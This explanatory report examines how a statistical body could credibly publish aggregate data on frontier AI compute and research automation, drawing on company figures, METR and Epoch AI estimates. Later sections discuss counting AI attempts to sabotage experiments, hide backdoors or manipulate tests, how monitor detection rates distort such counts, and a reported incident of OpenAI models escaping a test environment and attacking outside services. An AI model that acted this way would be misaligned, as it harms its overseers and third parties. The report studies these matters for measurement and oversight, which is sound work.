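# How a body publishing aggregate data on frontier AI could earn trust

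## What does a body that publishes aggregate data on frontier AI do?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train these systems. Laws often identify them by whether they have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The companies know how much computing they use, what they use it for, and how much of the work of building new AI systems their existing systems already do, but outsiders mostly do not.

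A body that published aggregate data would put the same questions to every frontier developer at regular intervals and combine the answers. It would publish totals, averages or distributions across several companies, but never one company's own figure. Statistical offices have long done this for wages, prices and factory output. Nobody appears to do all of this for frontier AI, so any account of how it would work is inferred from other fields.

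Compute means computing work, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A respondent is a company that supplies data about itself to the body. Official statistics are figures that a public body produces for general use under a statistics law or code. A semi-official body is a private or intergovernmental producer outside that system whose figures governments and markets still rely on, such as the International Energy Agency with its oil data. A body for AI data could be official or semi-official.

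### One figure, from company records to publication

Suppose there are five frontier developers, and the body publishes the total compute they used for training last quarter. All the quantities in this example are invented.

The figure comes from each company's logs of which chips ran which jobs, and for how long. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, describes two ways to turn such records into a number. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. If Company A ran 50,000 chips for 60 days, each averaging 40% of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it used about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The parameter-based method multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training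 data), then by six, a common rule of thumb. If Company A's model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 34 trillion tokens, this method gives 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

The company then fills in a form, which has to define what counts as training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's count includes synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning as well as the first large training run. Even a company that has calculated this figure for the regulator could not reuse it directly, because the legal figure covers a model's whole training, while the statistical figure covers one quarter. The compute for a five-month run would have to be divided between quarters.

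Staff then check the data. UNECE's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), a description of statistical work maintained by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, divides this into two steps. In the first, staff look for outliers, gaps and duplicates. In the second, they correct or fill in values and flag every value they change. For Company A, they could compare the results of the two methods, which differ by only 2%; Erben and colleagues list this kind of agreement among the possible ways to verify a declared amount. If a return is a thousand times too large, somebody probably mistook the unit, and staff can settle it with a telephone call. A missing return is harder to handle, because a survey of thousands of households can estimate a missing household from similar ones, but among five frontier developers there may be no similar one.

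The body then adds up the five returns. In units of 10²⁶ operations, they are 1.0, 2.4, 3.1, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 8.0. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error margin in estimates of training compute. If all five companies erred by that much in the same direction, the total would be off by 2.4, as much as the second-largest company's entire return. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but companies that use the same method may well make the same errors.

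Staff compare the total with those from earlier quarters and with outside evidence. They also apply disclosure control, methods that stop a reader from working out one respondent's figure from the published ones. The body then publishes the total with notes on how it was made. If Company B later finds a fault in its logs, the body issues a revision.

### Who would use it

UNECE counts policymakers, researchers, businesses and the public as the users of statistics. Regulators are the clearest example of users of data on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents. The Act also allows the threshold to be updated as technology changes.

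Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that catches only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To set it, the Commission would have to know how many models lie above each possible threshold. It could not learn this from the quarterly total, but a table of counts, which is also aggregate data, could be compiled from the same forms. Erben and colleagues had no such table. They write that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models that had shared detailed information on training methods or compute allocation, and much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

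Spending on AI tends to rise with compute, so a finance ministry or an investor could also use the compute total as a rough gauge of spending, and an electricity planner might compare it with forecasts of demand. The total is a weaker measure of what AI systems can do than it used to be. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now get some of their gains from extra computing when a model answers a question, which a count of training compute can miss. Systems could therefore improve for a year while the total stayed the same.

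### Trust and trustworthiness

None of these uses works unless people believe the number. In *Trustworthiness of statistical inference* (2021), the statistician David Hand uses dictionary definitions to distinguish trust, our degree of belief that someone or something is reliable and truthful, from trustworthiness, the extent to which they deserve that belief. An office that secretly distorts its figures may be fully trusted until somebody finds out. People may also distrust an office that has been honest. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), the standard American guide, attributes some of the recent loss of trust to public figures who disparage particular releases or agencies.

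Hand follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in putting trustworthiness before trust: "Trust is the response, trustworthiness is what we have to judge." The statistician Spiegelhalter argues in *Don't ask for trust in statistics, earn it* that an institution should work on showing that it deserves trust, rather than ask how to raise trust in itself. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation named the first pillar of its code of practice Trustworthiness for this reason. Its advice in *The Code Pillars* comes down to telling the truth, doing the work well, and continuing to do both.

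That last part is difficult for a new body, which has no record to show. Hand offers two partial solutions. First, someone people already trust can vouch for the body. Second, the body can make itself vulnerable by giving others the means to check its promises and penalise it for breaking them. A compute body, for example, might let outside statisticians inspect the raw returns under an oath of secrecy, and accept legal penalties for leaks. Both approaches make it riskier to publish a false total, though they don't guarantee that the total is correct.

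O'Neill's position requires people to judge trustworthiness, which is difficult. The National Academies observe that few users have the resources to verify a statistic, so they rely on the agency's reputation. Most readers of the compute total would never see a chip log. They would judge the body by its staff, its rules and how it behaved when a figure embarrassed someone. Trust also matters in its own right, because even a perfectly secure body would get poor data if companies thought it leaked.

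### The two kinds of trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as relying on someone's competence and willingness to do what you want, while being open to betrayal. Users of a compute body's data would rely on it to count correctly, and to publish the result even when a minister or a large company would prefer a different one. Respondents would rely on it to keep intruders out of its computers, and to refuse when an official asks for the data that a single company submitted.

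The National Academies set out separate principles for credibility among users and for trust among the people and organisations whose data an agency holds. Under the second, they list seven things these respondents expect. Respondents expect that nobody will hack the agency's systems or use their information for non-statistical purposes. They expect the agency to have a lawful and legitimate need for each item of data and to produce useful statistics. They also expect it to publish nothing that identifies them, control who sees their data, and keep its protections up to date.

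The second expectation matters most to an AI company. Suppose a company's return showed that it had trained a model past the EU's threshold without notifying the Commission. Under the guidance for statistical offices, the body should not pass that on. The UN Statistics Division's *The Basis of Official Statistics* advises that authorities should not use data collected solely for statistics in any investigation, legal proceeding or administrative decision about a person or company. A legal bar on such use is called a statistical-use rule. Under this rule, the body would sometimes hold evidence of a breach that many citizens would want it to report, but would not report it. The argument for the rule is that companies would answer less frankly if they expected their answers to reach an enforcer, and then neither the enforcer nor the public would learn much.

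This is more pressing for AI than for most statistics because one developer can account for so much of the data. One refusal hardly affects a household survey, but in the invented quarter above, the largest developer accounts for 3.1 of the 8.0, so its refusal alone would remove 39% of the total.

The two kinds of trust can also conflict, because with only five developers, the figures that outsiders can check best tend to be those that cover the fewest companies. Suppose the total rises from 5.0 to 8.0 in one quarter. An analyst doubts the increase and asks for a breakdown by the region where each developer has its head office. She has good estimates of chip purchases by European companies, so a European figure would let her test at least part of the total. But only one of the developers is European, so that figure would reveal the company's confidential number, 0.6. The body can publish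 the figure and expose the company, or merge Europe with another region and leave the analyst with nothing she can test.

### The UN Fundamental Principles

Statisticians have a standard account of what earns both kinds of trust, a set of principles that the Conference of European Statisticians drew up in 1991. Countries in Central Europe had begun to move from central planning to market democracy at the end of the 1980s, and they needed figures that people would believe again. Ministers in the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted the principles in 1992, and the global UN Statistical Commission did so in 1994. Hungary, one of the countries that had left central planning, later brought them to the General Assembly with 48 co-sponsors, according to the Agency for Statistics of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Assembly endorsed them on 29 January 2014.

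The middle column of the table below condenses the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). The right-hand column is an inference about AI.

| Principle | What statistical agencies should do | What that could mean for the compute total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevance, impartiality, equal access | Compile useful figures and offer them impartially, to honour citizens' right to public information | Ministers, investors and rival developers see the total at the same moment |
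| 2. Professional standards | Choose methods on strictly professional grounds | Statisticians decide whether failed training runs count |
| 3. Accountability and transparency | Explain sources, methods and procedures | The body publishes its form, definitions and error margin |
| 4. Prevention of misuse | Comment, where they see fit, on misreadings and misuse | Staff correct a commentator who treats more compute as proof of more capable AI |
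| 5. Sources | Weigh quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents | Records from cloud providers replace some questions to developers |
| 6. Confidentiality | Keep data on individual people and companies strictly secret, and use them only for statistics | No developer's return goes to a regulator |
| 7. Legislation | Operate under published laws and rules | Anyone can read the body's mandate and secrecy rules |
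| 8. National coordination | Work consistently with other agencies in the country | Developers get one form instead of several |
| 9. International standards | Use shared concepts and methods | Training compute means the same in each country |
| 10. International cooperation | Work with other countries to improve statistics | Two countries avoid counting the same training run twice |

The UN's ten principles of official statistics have no heading for professional independence, which is the producer's freedom to choose methods, content and release times without political or commercial direction. The General Assembly calls it crucial in the preamble, and Principle 2 covers part of it. The principles are also not self-enforcing. The UN Statistics Division tells countries to write them into national law, and its *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* describes a new board with an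 advisory role. A private body for AI data would have no statistics law behind it unless a legislature passed one, so it would have to get the same effect from contracts and its own charter.

The list's emphasis also reflects its origin. It was meant to restore trust in figures that states had controlled, so most of the ten principles deal with how agencies choose, explain, share and coordinate their work. Only Principle 6 deals with respondents' secrets, while Principle 5 asks agencies to consider the burden on respondents. That may be enough for a national office with millions of respondents and legal power to compel answers to its main surveys. A compute body would depend on about five companies, each with lawyers and valuable secrets, and would probably have to spend far more of its effort on Principle 6 than its place in the list suggests.

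## What is published about frontier AI now, and why is it doubted?

Public information about how frontier developers use their chips and AI systems comes from three sources. The companies publish some figures about themselves, outsiders estimate others, and statistical surveys record whether firms and workers say they use AI.

### What the companies report about themselves

The companies' most closely watched figures measure the automation of AI research, meaning the share of the work of building AI systems that AI does itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index that sorts this work into six levels, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, "AI collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "AI leads", it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. *Handoff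 at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, collects the latest values. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to assign each piece of work to a level. If those models count too much work as leading, the index is too high, and readers don't have the work records to check. Switching to a new rating model could also change the index even if the work stayed the same.

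Anthropic's other well-known figure is that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. Software logs every merge, so this is easy to count, although somebody must still decide who wrote a line that Claude drafted and an engineer changed. It is harder to work out what the figure means for research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on everything else, and each experiment needs both. If AI makes the coding instant, she can finish twice as many experiments, but no more than that unless the other work also gets faster. This limit came up in the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa on what a rise in Anthropic's code output implies. Kwa works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR but was giving his own opinion. Under the assumptions in this example, if code output more than doubles, either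 AI has also sped up the other half of the job or some of the new code adds little.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures effort instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. OpenAI adds up the running time of all its agents and converts it into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 therefore means 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, spread over agents working at the same time, and not three people's worth of research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the ratio had reached 5.7 by November.

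Agents' running time can rise much faster than research does. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If they all ran throughout, that one project used about 110,000 agent-workdays. Totals also depend on what is counted. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so counting all the time that sessions are open could give a total five times as large as counting only working time. *How agents are transforming work* instead measures how much text and code OpenAI's tools produce for each user. By June 2026 the median in OpenAI's research department was 56 times its level in November 2025, though nobody claims that research sped up by that much.

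OpenAI is fairly open about these weaknesses. It warns that "researcher" in its figures covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects, and that its counts miss some use of agents. Its researchers are each running more experiments, but they also have more compute than in 2025. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI also sells the agents, and its essay for business customers, *The work now within reach*, repeats the 3.1 figure in an argument about how much more work those customers can now afford to do.

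Google's best-known figures are older and come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, speaking to investors. In October 2024 he said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, but described it as code in which people had accepted suggestions from AI. A fifty-line file in which an engineer accepted one suggested line might fit the second description but not the first.

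### Who has checked the companies' figures

The fullest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

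Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't follow most of its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, and any body that collected the same facts would face it too. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much compute Anthropic gave to safety work, but this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

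METR's access still let it see estimates that the public could not. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was compatible with that number, but a reader would hardly have guessed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

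The companies' weakest evidence comes from asking their own staff. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff using its most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey's small sample and how its questions were framed, and pointed to its own past research on how badly people judge such gains.

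Even an accurate survey would leave room for dispute about how gains in people's productivity turn into faster progress. After an earlier survey suggested a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a real speed-up of about fivefold in people's work would be enough. A true fourfold gain would therefore put the company close to doubling its progress by Redwood's guess, but far from it by Anthropic's estimate.

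Outsiders can sometimes work out a figure that a company hasn't published. Anthropic has reported that its automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand records of agent activity on its most-used internal platform, or about 100,000 a week, and that people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues divide the weekly flags by the rate to get a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore read at most one in a million. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on three rounded numbers that Anthropic chose to release.

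### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. In September, its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched estimates of the computing capacity that five frontier developers use. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can in principle do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

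The estimate for OpenAI is the easiest of the five to follow, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out every step. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI seems to have rounded this figure, so it could be off by up to 50 megawatts. The figure most likely refers to the power the computing equipment draws, but Epoch allows a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other loads in the building, in which case the figure for the equipment alone would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a small allowance for error in OpenAI's own count, Epoch estimates 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

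The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. On Epoch's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. The total therefore depends on how many of each OpenAI has. Epoch doesn't know, so it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. That mix gives about 890 H100 equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total.

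Epoch gives each uncertain input a range, draws values from those ranges, and reports the median result and the span that holds the middle 90% of results. For OpenAI, that span runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch also made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and the hourly price of chips. This gave 1.64 million, which is close to the first estimate, based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

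The table gives the documentation's figures for December 2025. The last column lists the missing fact that would probably narrow each range most, based on what Epoch is least sure of.

| Developer | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | What its power figure includes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Its share of Google's chips |
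| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | Its own count of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | When its newest chips went live |

The width of each range depends largely on what the developer or its parent company has disclosed. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest, because SpaceX is now publicly traded and has described its data centres in some detail. Even so, the launch post gave 615,000 and the documentation gives 635,000. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Epoch widens this range because OpenAI may be biased. The memo also fits poorly with reported spending. It puts Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic spent only about 42%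 as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab raise another problem, since their parent companies also use chips for other work, such as advertising. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, of which 3.4 million were running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business, which also serves DeepMind's models to companies. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. That works out to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100 equivalents. Epoch calls its guess about Meta's split "pretty rough".

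If Google confirmed the 46%, the estimate for DeepMind would narrow from 1.0 to 2.5 million to about 1.2 to 2.1 million. The remaining uncertainty comes from how many chips Google owns and how quickly it installs them, which Google could also settle from its records. More data would not remove some doubts about definitions, such as whether OpenAI's compute includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

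A total for the five developers would be more reliable than most of the individual estimates. Epoch's median estimates add up to about 6.1 million. If the five errors were independent, Epoch's ranges would imply a margin of roughly 1.1 million either way, or 18%. But Epoch uses similar assumptions about installation delays for Google and Meta, and reuses parts of its OpenAI model for Anthropic, so the true margin is probably wider.

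Epoch publishes its code and the reason for each range, so a sceptic can change an assumption and run the model again. None of the companies offers as much for its own figures. But the sceptic can't check the results against the true figures. Epoch's estimates also describe available capacity, including idle chips, and don't separate training from other research or from answering users' questions. Even if the estimates were exact, they could not supply the quarterly total of training compute in the earlier example.

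### Surveys of firms that use AI

Government surveys have the legal standing and established methods that company posts lack, but they cover a different subject, business use of AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that about 18% had as of December 2025, and just under 22% expected to within six months. The share was above 35% in the information sector and roughly 10–15% in manufacturing and retail. By August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis had reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the overall share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

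The result depends heavily on what the survey counts. An earlier Census survey of 850,000 firms found that fewer than 6% regularly used AI in 2018, but the figure was 18% when researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees, because large firms had adopted AI sooner. In a Gallup survey of workers in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 26% said they used AI daily or often during the week, and another 19% said they used it at least sometimes during the year. These results don't contradict each other. The Census figure counts a firm where one person in marketing regularly uses AI the same way as a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

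Brookings proposes to fill this gap with a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI providers already count the tokens their models process, because they charge by the token. Under the proposal, they would convert this usage into a common unit so that image and text requests could be added together. They would tag it by the customer's industry and region, and share only aggregated, anonymous figures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the rules for measuring and reporting. The surveys would remain as a representative check, and between surveys the providers' data would show how heavily firms use AI. In the longer run, Brookings wants the national accounts to identify AI investment and AI services separately.

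The proposal spares firms another questionnaire, and the meters would be much more current than an annual survey. But if providers do the aggregating, statisticians receive only totals and can't check individual returns for outliers and unit mistakes, as they normally would. The industry tags could also be wrong. If a law firm buys research software built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's meter would record the software company as the customer, so the lawyers' use might count under software. And if a new model does the same job with half the tokens, the index could fall even though firms get just as much out of AI.

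The larger limitation for frontier AI is that the surveys and the index both measure customers. A frontier developer is one respondent among hundreds of thousands in a Census survey, and asking whether it used AI in the past two weeks yields no useful information. The providers' meters could in principle record a developer's own use of its models, but Brookings designed the index to track how AI spreads through the economy and doesn't ask for that data.

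### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

This leaves independent estimators as the main outside source on the developers, so it matters who pays them. Epoch has had one serious dispute about this. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a test for AI models made up of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch did not mention in the release that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

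More importantly, the acknowledgement did not say that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch confirmed this in January 2025, after a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. With such access, a company could train a model on the test or use the answers to choose its methods, and an outsider could not tell from a score of 25% whether it had done either.

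Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch then said in a fuller statement that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would hold back the solutions to 50 so that it could test for an unfair advantage.

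When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the released model differed from the announced one, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer. But because the funding and the access were both undisclosed at first, many people were ready to believe that OpenAI had cheated.

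The dispute doesn't directly affect Epoch's compute estimates, which rest on published inputs and code, but it shows that nonprofit status guarantees little. Epoch had no shareholders and no obvious wish to flatter OpenAI, yet it accepted a contract that kept its funder's name from the people who used its work. In David Hand's terms, people may have trusted Epoch to the right degree, but they lacked a fact they needed to judge whether it deserved that trust. A body publishing AI data would do better to name its funders and publish their contract terms before it releases its first figure, and to refuse money if the contract requires secrecy about the funding.

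### The missing figures

Suppose a legislator asks how much of AI research AI systems now do across the whole industry, and whether the share rose last quarter. Anthropic's figure is 26% for August, on a scale that its own models applied. OpenAI's is 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday for November. These can't be averaged because they use different units, and a remark by Google's chief executive about code doesn't answer the question either. Pistillo and colleagues describe such disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own metrics. Any of the companies could stop publishing when its figures became awkward, and the legislator couldn't tell whether that was the reason or the company had just been busy.

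Epoch's satellite images and financial filings don't show who did the research inside a building. METR came closest to finding out, but it examined one company, once, by invitation. The Census Bureau has the power and the confidentiality rules to ask every developer the same question every quarter, but it currently surveys firms in general about their use of AI. An answer would require three things that nobody now has together: comparable internal records from all five developers for the same months, the right to query them, and enough of the companies' confidence to get honest returns.

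## What should be counted, and how can companies count it the same way?

Even if all five frontier developers agreed to answer the legislator's question, nobody could add up their answers unless they had counted the same thing. Published definitions of "AI research and development" (AI R&D), for example, differ. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also includes research on safety and security. If a company devotes a fifth of its research to safety, and AI does half of the other research but none of the safety work, then AI does 50% of the company's R&D under the first definition and 40% under the second.

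The unit of counting also affects the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that planners who expect very advanced AI to be decades away should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If AI does 70 of a company's 100 research tasks in a month, but those 70 would take people only 30% of the hours needed for all 100, the company has passed the halfway mark only if it counts tasks rather than hours.

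### The 14 metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how much of the research AI does, whether that speeds up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table summarizes them and gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
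| | 2. AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | 6. Staff estimates of AI use and productivity gains | High | Low |
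| | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | 8. How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
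| | 12. Division of compute among uses | Moderate to high | High |
| | 13. Compute's share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| | 14. What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Companies would find it easiest to publish benchmark scores and staff surveys, but these are weak evidence of what happens inside a company. Benchmarks leave out most of the vague goals and long projects of real research, and surveys record only the impressions of staff.

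Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, for four of the metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of compute, and compute's share of spending. Companies have reasons to keep all four private, so the public could learn something from an aggregate that it would not learn otherwise.

Compute's share of R&D spending is the easiest of the four to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts and tax rules define R&D. The share should rise if AI replaces researchers' labour, but it also rises when compute gets more expensive. For example, a company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on other research costs has a share of 60%. If compute prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 69%.

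### Dividing compute among uses

The twelfth metric is how a company splits its compute among pre-training (the first large training run), later rounds of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of its models, and service to customers. If the share for internal use grows, AI agents may be doing more of the research. Comparing internal use with customer use helps to distinguish this change from the growth of the company as a whole.

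Companies already track their compute closely to control costs and plan capacity, but they lack a shared set of categories. Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job on a company's computers, and a second program that labels the logs of AI agents. Companies would still need rules for labeling hard cases. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers to a problem, and training then rewards the good ones. One company might count generating the answers as training, while another might count it as internal use.

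The paper rates this metric as highly sensitive because it shows rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

A share can also mislead. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute on its own agents and 40 on customers, so internal use is 20% of the combined total. If the company then moves its customers to a smaller model that needs half the compute, the internal share rises to 33%, although the agents do the same work as before. Publishing the amounts as well as the shares would show that only customer compute had changed, but the amounts are more sensitive.

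### Counting attempts to subvert research

The tenth metric covers cases in which an AI system sabotages an experiment, hides a backdoor in code, or manipulates a test result during real work. The company would record what the AI attempted, when, on what task, how the attempt was discovered, and how severe it was. It would also judge whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Collecting this data takes a lot of monitoring software and compute. Publishing it could damage confidence in the company's products and reveal weaknesses to attackers.

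The body would first have to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. A company could record this as one incident, as 700, or as one per service attacked. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose these events.

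A low count may also mean poor detection. Suppose AI systems make 50 sabotage attempts at one company, which catches 90% of them, and 200 at another, which catches 10%. The companies report 45 and 20, so the second looks safer. The third metric could help correct for this, because it tests whether a company's monitors notice when staff instruct an AI to attempt sabotage. If those tests gave the right detection rates, the body could divide each company's count by its rate to recover the totals of 50 and 200. But an AI may be easier or harder to catch when it sabotages on instruction than when it does so unprompted, so the corrected figures would be rough.

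### Rules for counting training compute

Compute seems easier to count than incidents, and at least two sets of rules for counting training compute already exist. The European Commission (2025) wrote one as an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum published another in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum is an association of large AI companies, so its rules come from the industry they would cover.

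The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions of a model and recomputation (calculations repeated to save memory). It would also have developers report only the best variant of each model in a fixed period, such as six months. There is a technical argument for each choice, but each also reduces the count or the paperwork. The Commission excludes recomputation too, so a rule written by companies isn't necessarily wrong. Still, someone without a stake in the result should decide what to exclude, and the two sets of rules leave many of those decisions open.

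Failed runs are one example. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how capable a particular model might be. But a body describing the industry has reason to count abandoned runs, because they use chips and electricity just as successful runs do.

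The Commission's rules for synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training, depend on what a company does with the data. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If the experiment fails and the company discards everything, it need not count any. It also doesn't have to count compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, so a company could lower its total by publishing a dataset.

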